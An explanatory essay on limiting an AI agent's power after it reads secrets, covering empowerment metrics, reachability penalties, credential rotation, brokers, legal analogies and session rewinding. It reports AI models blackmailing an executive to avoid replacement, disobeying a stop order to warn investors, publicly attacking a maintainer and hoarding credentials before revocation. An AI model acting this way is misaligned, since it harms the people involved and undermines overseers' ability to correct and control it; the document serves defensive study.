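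The repaired version of POWER also falls when the company changes codes, but on a different scale. If each of the 256 combinations has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent submits all its orders at once, its expected reward is 256/257, or 0.996, with eight codes. With three codes it is 8/9, or 0.889, and with none it is barely more than 1/2. Changing five codes therefore removes five of the eight bits but only about a fifth of the POWER that the codes had added, because an agent that can choose among eight outcomes will usually find one with a high reward. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the company fears one particular theft or any theft at all. Both measures treat a ten-dollar account the same as a ten-million-dollar one, so a company would want to weight the accounts before acting on either.

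### Measuring an agent that is already running

A working agent is harder to analyse than eight independent codes because it has thousands of files and nobody can list the states it might bring about. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from transcripts. The method uses the agent's actual choices instead of the maximum over possible choices, and a trained neural network estimates how much each action reveals about what comes later. This avoids crediting an agent with passwords it has never seen, because the agent is very unlikely to type them.

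In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shop's website and use them to reach the administration panel. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. Without that memory, it failed on the same site with the same tools. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The estimate of mutual information can be negative, although the true value cannot. The estimator had no prior information that logging in was important, so the method could be useful for spotting moments when an agent gains control of something.

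The measure is less useful for finding power that an agent holds in reserve. It gave high scores to the act of typing. If an agent reads a password in March and uses it in June, it may do nothing remarkable in between, so an estimate based on its behaviour would show little until June. Song and colleagues also say that the measure does not capture influence through others, which would include passing the password to another agent. High scores can also reflect activity rather than control. Alibaba's Qwen model scored well on one set of tasks partly because it strayed to real websites outside the test in 40 percent of its runs.

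An auditor could look at the agent's stored notes instead. But *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that existing memory systems store conclusions as settled facts, without their uncertainty. A note containing an account code would show that the agent once had the code, but the auditor would still have to check whether it works.

### Reading before revocation

A poor measure does more harm once designers start rewarding agents for doing well on it. Suppose they want an agent that does not accumulate power, so they deduct one point for every hour it holds the vault permission. The agent has eight payments to make over an eight-hour day. If it looks up each code when the payment is due, it holds the permission all day and loses eight points. If it reads all eight codes in the first hour and then gives up the permission, it loses only one point and still makes all eight payments. If the designers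 deduct points only for permissions held at the end of the day, an agent that reads the codes early loses none.

The agent can behave like this without plotting anything. Programmers write software that reads a file once and keeps the contents, because repeated requests are slow. An agent that expects to lose its access has a further reason to read the codes before that happens. For any goal that concerns the accounts, it can do at least as well with the codes as without them, since it can always leave them unused.

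Turner and colleagues studied similar behaviour. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and that this often includes avoiding shutdown. An agent that reads information before its access is revoked keeps its options open without resisting anyone. The proofs cover perfectly optimal agents in finite, fully observed worlds, so they can't be used to predict what a particular language model will do. They do suggest that designers should not count on an agent having goals that make early reading unattractive.

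### Penalising what the agent cannot unlearn

If learning is irreversible, designers might penalize the agent for irreversible changes instead of for permissions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) develops such a penalty for physical damage. The penalty is meant to make an agent walk around a vase instead of through it, without needing a specific rule about vases.

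Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from state *x* to state *y*. A simple penalty would be 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), where *s* is the current state and *s*′ is a baseline for comparison. It charges the agent if it can no longer get back to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum with any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one, and opening a file with eight codes would cost no more than opening a file with one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared how many states remain within reach:

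*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × the sum over all *N* states *y* of max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

The agent's reward is then its task reward minus β × *d*, where β sets how much the penalty matters.

The choice of baseline matters. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes made by others. In one simulation, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. An office agent with the same baseline might have a reason to keep its colleagues from reading their mail if the state included what they know. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step.

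The penalty can be applied to knowledge by defining the agent's state as which of the eight codes it knows, which gives 256 possible states. An agent with vault access that has read nothing can still reach all of them. Once it reads one code, and assuming perfect recall, it can reach only the 128 states in which it knows that code, so *d* is 1/2. The second code adds a penalty of 1/4, the third 1/8, and the eighth 1/256. The penalty discourages reading, but it is 128 times as large for the first code as for the last, although each gives the agent one more account.

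The result is worse when the agent gives up access. Suppose it has read nothing and permanently gives up its vault permission. It can never learn any of the codes, so 255 of the 256 states are out of reach and the penalty is 255/256, the same as the total for reading all eight codes. If the agent reads everything first, giving up the permission afterwards adds no further penalty. An agent under this penalty therefore has a reason to keep access it doesn't need, and reading all the codes before resigning is again penalized no more than resigning without reading any.

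The designers can fix this by changing what they count. Krakovna and colleagues treat relative reachability as one of a family of penalties in which designers may choose the sources of value and their weights. For the vault, they could count only whether the agent can still be ignorant of each code. Reading a code then adds 1/8 to the penalty, and giving up access adds nothing. If a payment earns 1 point and β is 4, the agent gains by reading the code for that payment, because it loses only half a point. Reading the other seven would lose it 3.5 points and earn nothing, so it leaves them unread. The designers must also count copies that the agent could open later. Otherwise, it could save the whole file unread without a penalty.

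This works because somebody listed the eight secrets in advance. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that would not depend on such lists, and a company often does not know which of its files contain something dangerous until an agent has opened them. Without a list, the penalty applies to all learning. The agent cannot unlearn the supplier's address, the invoice date or the folder layout, so learning any of these makes a state of ignorance unreachable, just as learning a bank code does. Comparison with the baseline exempts only what the agent would have learned by doing nothing, which is very little for an agent that works by reading. If β is low enough to let the agent read the invoices, it will also read the codes whenever they save it a little time, and raising β enough to prevent this will keep it away from the invoices too.

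## Making a known secret useless

The company can ask the payment service to issue a new code and refuse the old twelve-digit one, without deleting any copies. Security engineers call this rotation. The agent keeps the old digits but, as in the eight-account calculation, loses almost all its power over that account. Rotation also deals with copies the company could not trace or delete, such as the one in the supplier's inbox, because every copy depends on the same entry in the payment service's records.

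The administrator must take the agent off the vault's list before anyone saves the new code there, or the agent could read that one too. An email giving the accounts department the new code would also give it to the agent if the agent reads that mailbox. The company's other programs need the new code before the old one stops working, so services often accept both for a while, and the agent's copy still works until that period ends. Somebody should also check what happened before the change, because rotation, like revocation, doesn't reverse payments and may not disable other credentials that the agent created with the old code.

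### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from the moment the agent reads a secret to the moment the last service stops accepting it:

*W* = *t*(replaced) − *t*(read)

An agent that reads a newly created secret can use it for 15 minutes if it is an access token with that lifetime, or for 90 days if it is a key that the company replaces on that schedule. If the agent reads each one at a random time before it stops working, it has an average of seven and a half minutes to use the token and 45 days to use the key. The agent might save both in its progress notes and open them again the next morning, 15 hours later. By then the token has expired, but there is a more than 99 percent chance that the key still works.

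A company that notices the leak can replace the key early. If it notices after two days and replaces the key at once, the leaked key works for at most two days. The token expires long before then, whether or not anyone notices the leak.

Short token lifetimes give much less protection against an agent that acts immediately. At one payment order per second, it could submit 900 orders before a 15-minute token expires. The 15-minute limit also holds only if the agent can't get another token. If it has a refresh token that lasts a month, or can still read the vault, it can keep acting for as long as that access lasts.

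### How long leaked keys keep working

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites for keys that programs use to identify themselves to cloud, payment and messaging services. They tested each candidate with a harmless request and found 1,748 working keys from 14 providers. Older snapshots of the sites showed that these keys had been public for 12 months on average, and the longest for 60 months, as far back as the researchers looked.

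A typical leaked key probably stops working sooner than this, because the search could count only keys whose owners had not yet replaced them. Of 654 strings in the payment company Stripe's key format, 277 still worked. Demir and colleagues attribute the failures in such distinctive formats to keys that somebody had already revoked or replaced. This suggests that many owners do revoke or replace leaked keys, but those who don't do it early may not do it for years.

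The researchers then emailed the affected organizations and advised them to take the key off the page and revoke it at the service. Within two weeks, the number of keys still on display fell by 50 percent, but the number that still worked fell by only 26 percent, from 1,175 to 865. After nearly six months, 660 still worked. Like the administrator with the vault, many organizations had stopped new readers from finding the key but left it usable by anyone who already had a copy.

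Demir and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some owners may have thought that removal was enough, and others may have used one key for so many purposes that it would have been hard to replace. The busiest websites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones, which would fit the second explanation. The 119 working keys for GitHub, where programmers store code, gave access to 9,720 collections of code, and one key alone opened 3,496.

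One organization replied that it had published its key on purpose, because the key could only add data to a single stream. Such narrow permissions make a secret of little use even while it remains valid. However, several other owners who gave similar answers were wrong about what their keys allowed. The researchers recommend short-lived credentials and automatic rotation to service providers, because these don't depend on anyone noticing a leak.

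### Protecting the past and recovering the future

In cryptography, a messaging system has forward secrecy if a key stolen today cannot decrypt earlier messages. It has post-compromise security if the thief can no longer read new messages once the system has replaced its keys.

A simple scheme can provide forward secrecy without protecting later messages. After each message, both phones compute the next key from the current one, *k*(*n*+1) = *H*(*k*(*n*)), where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They then delete the old key. A thief who copies the fifth key can't work back to the fourth, but can compute the sixth and every one after it. To recover, the phones must mix a fresh random value that the thief does not see into the next key.

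Rotation gives the company post-compromise security, provided the new code is random. An agent that knows the old password was "Harbour-March" can guess that the new one is "Harbour-April". But rotation does not restore the secrecy of what the agent has already read. If the vault record also listed the supplier's prices, the agent still knows them. If the agent copied an encrypted archive and its key, it can still open that copy after the company re-encrypts the original with a new key.

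Forward secrecy therefore has to be in place before the agent reads anything. For example, the company could encrypt each month's records under an unrelated key, so that an agent with December's key cannot open November's records. This limits how much the agent can learn from one read, but does not make it forget what it learned.

Companies can also make the mistake of changing the key that encrypts their stored passwords without changing the passwords. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that encrypts its store of credentials under a new key whenever the contents change. Somebody who stole an earlier storage key can't open the new version. But if the passwords inside are the same, anyone who opened the earlier version already has them. Yu and colleagues therefore also require the passwords themselves to be replaced regularly and the old ones revoked at the services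 that accept them.

### Letting a broker use the credential

The company would not have needed to rotate the code if the agent had never seen it. A credential broker is a separate program that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. Zhou and Zhang call this approach credential separation.

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built a broker for services such as Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. At the start of a session, the agent receives a token that identifies it to the broker. The agent then submits a plan. The broker works out the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that are missing. It then checks every call and forwards the permitted ones with the user's real credentials. Permissions that the user granted only for that session expire when it ends.

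Suppose a malicious email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying to it. The agent's revised plan needs permission to delete mail, so the user sees a request that doesn't fit the task and can refuse it. In tests on synthetic tasks, MiniScope increased running time by 1 to 6 percent, not counting the time users take to respond.

MiniScope does not prevent misuse of a permission the agent already has. An agent that may send mail can send the wrong text to the wrong person. SUDP is stricter, because it can tie an approval to a single operation. The agent writes out a request, such as a payment of $500 to a named supplier, with an opaque reference in place of the credential. The user sees the full request on a trusted device and approves it with a passkey, which signs the value

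β = *H*(label ‖ *r* ‖ *H*(*o*)).

Here *o* is the exact operation, *r* is a random value that the broker accepts only once, and the label identifies the signature's purpose. The symbol ‖ joins the parts end to end, and *H* condenses them into a short fingerprint. If someone changes the amount after the user approves it, *H*(*o*) changes and the signature no longer matches. If someone submits the same approval twice, the broker rejects the second submission because *r* has already been used. The passkey also supplies the key that unlocks the stored credential, so a thief who copies the broker's disk can't read the credentials. The broker makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

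In a test with a simulated passkey, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a call. The demand on the user's attention is a bigger burden. Nobody would confirm every inbox check, so Yu and colleagues allow standing approvals for routine work like this. The protocol cannot protect a user who approves a harmful request, and an attacker who takes over the broker while it is running can copy the credential from its memory.

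Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however well it reasons. That seems right for the credential itself. The agent can still cause bad payments while the broker serves it, but once the company tells the broker to stop serving it, the agent has nothing left that the payment service would accept, so revocation works as well for the account code as for any other tool.

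The agent still learns from the service's replies. SUDP keeps the stored credentials out of them, but the rest of a reply may be sensitive too. A payment receipt might show the account's balance, and an inbox might contain a password-reset link, which is itself a credential. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should get only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore extends this principle to the data a service returns, and calls for redacting sensitive fields before the model sees them.

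A broker also doesn't help when the agent has to reason about the secret itself. The broker can pay an invoice without revealing the account code to the agent, but the agent can't review a confidential contract without reading it.

### Which secrets the owner can defeat

Passwords are easy to replace because only an editable database entry connects them to an account. To make other secrets useless, the owner would have to change something less convenient.

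Suppose the agent has read the company's plan to bid $4 million for a competitor on 1 March. The company can change the amount or the date, and the knowledge will be of little use anyway once the bid is public. But the company presumably had good reasons for choosing $4 million, so changing the plan has more drawbacks than changing a password. Even after a change, a rival who learned the old figure could still estimate roughly what the company thinks the competitor is worth.

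If the agent discovers a software flaw, such as a malformed order that gets past the payment service's check, the developers can write a patch that makes the knowledge useless against every machine that installs it. When many organizations run the same program, each stays exposed until it installs the patch, so the knowledge remains useful until the slowest one updates. Publishing the patch can also help attackers for a time, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then look for machines that still have it.

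Technical know-how loses value as technology advances, but its owner can do little to speed this up. The stolen formulas in Romer's example could still have been used to make good turbine blades, whatever General Electric did next. Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study included a similar case, in which models at a fictional military contractor had access to defence blueprints and a competitor asked for them. A real contractor could redesign its equipment so that an enemy with the old blueprints would look for weak points that no longer exist, but the competitor could still build the old design.

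Lasting facts about a person, such as their medical history or date of birth, cannot be replaced. Someone with an embarrassing secret can remove a blackmailer's leverage by revealing it first, but then suffers much of the harm the blackmailer threatened.

### An affair in the company's email

The best-known scenario in Anthropic's study involved a secret of this last kind. Each model played Alex, an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global strategy and that a new executive, Kyle, planned to replace Alex that day with a model that had opposite goals. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

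The researchers ran this version 100 times with each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and GPT-4o in 15 percent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent. The researchers saw no blackmail in a control version with no replacement and no conflict over goals.

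We can't estimate from these figures how often an office agent would blackmail anyone, because the researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. But the experiment showed that one fact, which the agent found during its assigned work, was enough to give it leverage over the person in charge of it.

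Nobody in the experiment closed the mailbox after the agent had read about the affair. Closing it would have kept the agent from finding more material, but the agent already had all it needed, and the company could not change the affair as it could change a leaked password. To carry out the threat, the agent needed only a way to send one message. Blocking its outgoing mail as well would have stopped it, as long as it had no other way to reach Kyle, his wife or anyone who might pass the story on.

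Later Claude models have done much better, with every one since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scoring zero on this evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and gave the models no practice with tools.

Some of the improvement was limited to situations resembling the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar ones. In experiments on an older model, Kutasov and colleagues got an equally large improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas. That training also carried over better to a broader assessment of the model's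 behaviour.

The newer models scored zero because they did not blackmail Kyle. They could still read the same emails and send the same message, so they had as much power over him as the models that did blackmail him.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in other simulated workplaces. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The researchers were searching for striking failures, so their examples are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. They also describe a real incident in which a software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

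In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on a founder's laptop when it found records suggesting he was deceiving his investors. It passed facts from his files to the lawyer who was winding up the company. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it still had the facts and a way to reach the investors, and it warned them while he was away.

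## Forbidding the use of knowledge that cannot be removed

If the agent read the supplier's prices along with the account code, the company can replace the code but not the prices, which it may have promised the supplier to keep confidential. The company can still forbid the agent to use them. Employers, governments and courts have long relied on prohibitions like this, because people who change jobs or sides remember what they learned.

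### Rules for people who cannot forget

When a manager leaves for a competitor, her employer may put her on garden leave. She is paid through her notice period, often several months, but can't come to work or start the new job. By the time she joins the competitor, her old employer has carried out or dropped many of the plans she knew.

Law firms use a restriction that covers one case instead of a whole job. Suppose a lawyer joins a firm that is suing her former client. The new firm can set up an ethical screen, which bars her from working on the case, opening its files or discussing it with the colleagues who handle it. The American Bar Association's model rules also deny her any share of the fee and require the firm to notify the former client in writing. She still remembers what she learned while representing the client, but the screen separates her from the people who could use it.

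Secrecy duties usually leave people free to take any job. Americans with a security clearance sign an agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing, because some secrets, such as the name of an informer, stay dangerous for decades. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his earnings from the book. Punishing the missed review simplifies enforcement, because proving that an author skipped a review is much easier than proving that a sentence came from a secret file.

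In US federal cases, one side sometimes sends the other privileged material by mistake, such as letters to its lawyer. A party that learns it has received such material must promptly return, destroy or set aside every copy. A lawyer on the receiving side who has read the letters still knows what they said, but that side may not use the contents while the court decides whether the privilege holds.

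Technology companies that show each other their plans sometimes agree to a residuals clause, which lets staff use whatever ideas remain in their unaided memory, as long as they did not memorize the documents on purpose. The owner of the plans can accept this because an engineer who reviewed a design will probably remember the general approach and forget the dimensions. Applying the same clause to an agent would be reckless, because if the contract counted the agent's stored notes as memory, it would permit the use of everything the agent had written down, including exact dimensions.

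### *PepsiCo v. Redmond*

A rule that lets a person take a new job but forbids them to use their old employer's secrets assumes that they can do the job without using those secrets. A US federal appeals court doubted this in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the full opinion.

William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California, which had annual revenues of more than $500 million. He had agreed in writing not to disclose or use confidential information, but he had not agreed to stay away from competitors. In November 1994, he accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, whose Gatorade far outsold PepsiCo's own sports drink. Redmond knew PepsiCo's strategy for the next three years, its pricing for 1995 and its "attack plans", which set aside extra money to support its brands against others in particular markets. PepsiCo feared that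 Quaker would know its plans and could respond in advance, for instance by underbidding it. It did not accuse Quaker of stealing a formula or a list of distributors.

Redmond and Quaker answered that he had promised to keep PepsiCo's secrets and would consult Quaker's lawyers before any decision that might involve them. They added that the two companies distributed their drinks so differently that PepsiCo's plans would be useless to him. The court thought the danger remained, because Quaker could anticipate PepsiCo's plans without copying them. Illinois law let judges block threatened as well as actual misuse of trade secrets. In the court's view, Redmond would inevitably rely on what he knew when making decisions about Gatorade, unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

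The same court had earlier held that taking a similar job at a competitor was not enough to justify such an order. But Redmond's knowledge was unusually detailed and bore directly on his new work, and the trial judge did not trust him. Redmond had told his superiors that he was still considering an offer he had already accepted. The judge observed that the only practical check on whether Redmond used the secrets would be Redmond's own word. The appeals court remarked that Redmond might merely have been negotiating, but it deferred to the judge, who had heard the witnesses.

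The order kept Redmond out of the new job through May 1995, about five and a half months, and permanently barred him from using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The appeals court indicated that a permanent ban on the work would have been harder to defend. But when the temporary ban ended, the 1995 plan still had seven months to run, and most of the three-year strategy lay ahead. From then on, PepsiCo had to rely on Redmond not to use or disclose what he knew. The judge had found him too unreliable for that in December, though a court order now required it.

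Lawyers call this reasoning the inevitable disclosure doctrine, and some courts reject it, mainly because it gives the employer a non-compete agreement that the employee never signed and received nothing for. For this reason, a California appeals court refused to adopt the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The 2016 federal trade secrets statute does not let judges stop somebody from taking a job, and any conditions they place on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005), an article from the US law firm Seyfarth, described the law as unresolved ten years after the PepsiCo case. According to Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, the doctrine has been used less than people expected after that decision.

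### Jurors told to disregard evidence

Psychologists have used jurors to test whether people can keep what they know out of a decision. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it, and US courts presume that they do. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), an article for trial lawyers, describes an exception that the Supreme Court made in 1968. If one defendant's confession incriminates another, courts do not trust jurors to ignore it when judging the second defendant, however carefully the judge instructs them.

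The legal scholar Sklansky (2013) distinguishes forgetting, which nobody can do at will, from disregarding, which people may be able to do. In one experiment he discusses, mock jurors who had deliberated together changed their verdicts but not their beliefs when a judge told them to disregard evidence.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not fully cancel the effect. The paper describes the remaining effect as small but quite robust. For evidence against the defendant, this effect was smaller when the judge gave a reason that jurors could appreciate, such as unreliability, and larger when the judge gave no reason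 or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

Results vary widely between experiments. Sklansky lists 33, including one from the 1950s in which jurors told to ignore a defendant's insurance awarded higher damages, and one from 1973 in which an instruction eliminated the effect of a prior conviction. He points out that some researchers compared instructed jurors only with jurors who had never heard the evidence. That comparison shows whether the instruction removed the evidence's whole effect, but not whether it reduced it. The equivalent standard for an agent is counterfactual forgetting, which requires the agent to behave as it would have if it had never seen the secret.

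Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, made both comparisons. They gave American participants a deliberately ambiguous case about $5,200 missing from an employer's safe. Some also heard about an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. Converted from odds into percentages, the results were roughly as follows:

| What the participants heard | Voted guilty |
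|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, with no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, with a plain instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, with an explanation that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, with a request to make an effort because disregarding is difficult | 75% |
| Wiretap, with a small bonus for matching the majority who had not heard it | 75% |

The plain instruction removed about a third of the wiretap's effect, and the best alternatives removed about half. The odds of a guilty vote were 12.5 times as high with the wiretap as without it, and still 3.6 times as high after the plain instruction. Engel and colleagues recruited these groups at different times, so the comparisons are less reliable than in a single randomized experiment. Participants also decided alone, while real jurors can remind one another what to ignore.

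The same study found no significant effect from the defendant's criminal record in any of five versions, so there was no effect for an instruction to remove. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024), whose larger experiment gave 624 people a murder case, has a similar problem. A judge's instruction to ignore an old conviction made no significant difference, but neither did the conviction itself. Adding four more measures, including having jurors promise in advance to disregard such evidence, lowered the odds of a guilty verdict by about a third compared with the instruction alone, though this result was only just significant on a one-sided test.

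These figures can't predict how well a language model obeys an instruction to disregard something, but they show why the type of secret matters. Sklansky argues that instructions to jurors need only work well enough that the remaining errors are small compared with a trial's other imperfections. That standard is sensible for information that shifts a judgment slightly but poor for an account code, because an agent that breaks the ban once in 100 times can still empty the account.

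### Which of these conditions hold for an agent

The order against Redmond protected PepsiCo at first by keeping him out of a role. After that, PepsiCo's protection depended on the plans going out of date, on somebody detecting any misuse, and on Redmond fearing the penalty. A ban on use does not lower an agent's remaining power unless it also closes a channel. If the agent from the eight-account example obeys an order not to use its codes, it is still able to choose any of the 256 outcomes, and the company is relying on it to keep obeying.

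Keeping an agent out of a role is easier than keeping a manager out. An agent has no career to protect, so the objection that prevailed in California is much weaker, and the company pays no salary during garden leave. The company can also replace the agent with a new session of the same model, which has the same skills but has never opened the supplier's record. Quaker could not hire a copy of Redmond who had never worked for PepsiCo. But the screen between the two sessions has to cover everything they share. If both use the same memory store, the replacement may find the prices there.

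Waiting helps less with an agent than with a person. Old prices lose value whoever knows them, but a manager who has been on leave for six months may also have forgotten the figures and remember only that a supplier was cheap. An agent's notes stay exact. The length of a ban should therefore depend only on how long the secret stays useful, which means that a ban on using an account code would be permanent if nobody ever replaced the code.

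A court cannot jail an agent or take its royalties, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company, which must then control the agent by other means. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Tracing responsibility is harder when agents from several organizations work together. Blycha and colleagues explain that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, and that courts answer such questions slowly and after the fact. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and having software check the legal terms each time the agent acts.

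A platform could also penalize an agent's provider by refusing to admit the agent. In the economic model in Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* (2026), the provider does not bear all the harm its agent causes and so invests too little in safety. They favour a system in which platforms must accept agents that meet verifiable standards and may exclude the rest, which gives providers a reason to comply. One standard is data minimization, which could protect the supplier's prices because the agent might never see them.

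The company's greatest advantage over PepsiCo is in detection. The judge had only Redmond's word, but a company that runs its own agent can record every document it opens, every message it sends and every tool it uses. This record may be enough to detect the use of an account code, because the digits appear in the payment order. The influence of a price list is harder to detect. Suppose the agent reads the supplier's prices and later opens negotiations with a competing supplier by offering $9,200. The record contains both events, but it does not show whether the first affected the second.

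The company can investigate this by restoring the agent's saved inputs, running the negotiation 100 times with the price list and 100 times without it, and comparing the opening offers. Engel and colleagues had to compare different people, because a juror who has heard a case can't hear it again as if for the first time. The company can restart the same agent from the same inputs as often as it likes. If the offers average $9,200 with the list and $10,000 without it, the prices are probably influencing the agent despite the ban, and the company can take the agent off the negotiation.

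Such a test can miss rare misuse. If the agent breaks the ban in one run out of 100, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 runs will contain no breach. The company must also remove more than the list. Sklansky describes a theory that jurors fit evidence into a story, so that each item changes how they understand the others. An agent's plans can likewise reflect a price list without quoting it, so the runs without the list must start from before the agent read it or leave out everything the agent wrote afterwards. The company can't do any of this when another firm runs the agent and keeps its records. It then has a confidentiality agreement and the option of going to court, much like PepsiCo.

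## Forgetting within a running session

The company could test whether the price list influenced the agent by restarting it from inputs saved before it read the list. As a remedy, the company can also end the session that contains the prices and continue from the earlier point. No court could have used this remedy on William Redmond, because he could not be made to forget PepsiCo's pricing for 1995.

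Restoring a session's earlier state is the best reply to the argument that an agent can never return to ignorance. That argument assumed perfect recall, but a session leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the software restores the state from before the agent read the price list, the agent returns to the information set it was in then and can no longer tell which possible price list is the real one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that forgetting designed into an agent follows predictable rules, which makes it easier to model than human forgetting.

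A restart works only if no copy of the prices survives where the agent can find it, for instance in a notes file or with a helper agent. It doesn't reverse anything the agent did outside the session, such as emailing the prices to someone. The company must also give up the work the agent did after reading the prices, or have it redone.

### Rewinding in existing software

Some agent software has a rewind command. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a developer picks a request, and the system undoes it and every request after it. ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that the software stops sending the undone requests to the model, so the model "effectively forgets" them. The requests stay in a log for debugging and auditing, and developers must restore outside systems themselves. Information the agent stored for the user or the whole application also stays, so if the agent saved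 the account code among the user's details, it may find the code there at the next request.

Claude Code treats files and conversation separately, so a user can restore both or only one. Restoring only the files removes the agent's edits but leaves everything it read in its context. The kit for building custom agents has a command that restores only the files, according to Claude Code's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. Restoring only the conversation removes a password from the context but leaves any note the agent saved to disk. Restoring both comes closest to a real restart, although it doesn't undo changes the agent made to files through shell commands or most edits by sub-agents.

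Anthropic also lets users replace part of a conversation with a summary. This frees space in the context but does not erase the information. The summary may repeat the password, and the original messages stay in the session's transcript, where Claude can still refer to them.

### A session as a chain of states

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, worked out what it would take for a running agent to forget something exactly. They describe a session as a series of steps. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*(*t*), such as a user's message, a tool's reply or a retrieved memory, and moves to a new state:

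*R*(*t*) = *F*(*R*(*t* − 1), *o*(*t*))

The state *R* includes the model's cached computation, its working memory and any plans it has not yet carried out. *F* is the fixed-weight model together with the software that runs it.

Suppose the secret first enters the session at step τ. Imagine a second session that starts from the same state and receives the same observations, except with the secret removed from *o*(τ). Call its states *R*′(*t*). When the real session has reached step *T*, a method achieves counterfactual forgetting if and only if it turns *R*(*T*) into *R*′(*T*). If the model chooses its words partly at random, the resulting state need not be identical to *R*′(*T*), but the agent's future behavior must follow nearly the same probabilities from either state.

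An agent can fail this standard by forgetting too much or too little. It must not know the prices or act on anything it concluded from them, but it must still know the supplier's address and the invoice date.

The two sessions start from the same state and receive the same observations before step τ, so they pass through the same states until then. The company has therefore already computed the first part of the clean session. It can return to the end of that part by discarding the cached computation from step τ onward.

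The company can't safely keep any state produced after the secret enters the session. The model works from its whole context whenever it writes, so the secret may have affected any later answer. If the agent put that answer in a summary and based a plan on the summary, the plan may depend on the secret too. Some later items probably don't depend on it, but to certify one as clean, somebody would have to show that the model produced it without using the secret. Yao and colleagues assume that nobody can trace influence that finely.

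### How many steps the company must replay

The company has two ways to obtain a state of the clean session. It can look up a state it has stored, or it can run *F* to move forward by one step. If the secret changed every state from τ onward, the last stored state that also belongs to the clean session is *R*(τ − 1). From there the company must run *F* once for each of the steps τ, τ + 1 and so on up to *T*, which makes

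*T* − τ + 1 steps.

In this worst case no exact method can use fewer, and replaying the session from just before the secret uses exactly this many.

If the agent reads the secret at turn 80 of a 100-turn session, the first 79 states are clean, so the company replays only turns 80 to 100, which is 21 steps. If the agent read the secret at turn 5, the company must replay 96 steps, almost as many as starting over. A 1,000-turn session with the secret at turn 980 also needs 21 steps. The number of steps depends on how long the agent kept working after the read, so each turn that passes before anyone notices the problem adds one.

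A company that only wants the account code out of the context can go back to turn 79 without replaying anything, but it loses everything the agent did in the last 21 turns. Replay is worth doing when that work was useful and mostly unrelated to the code.

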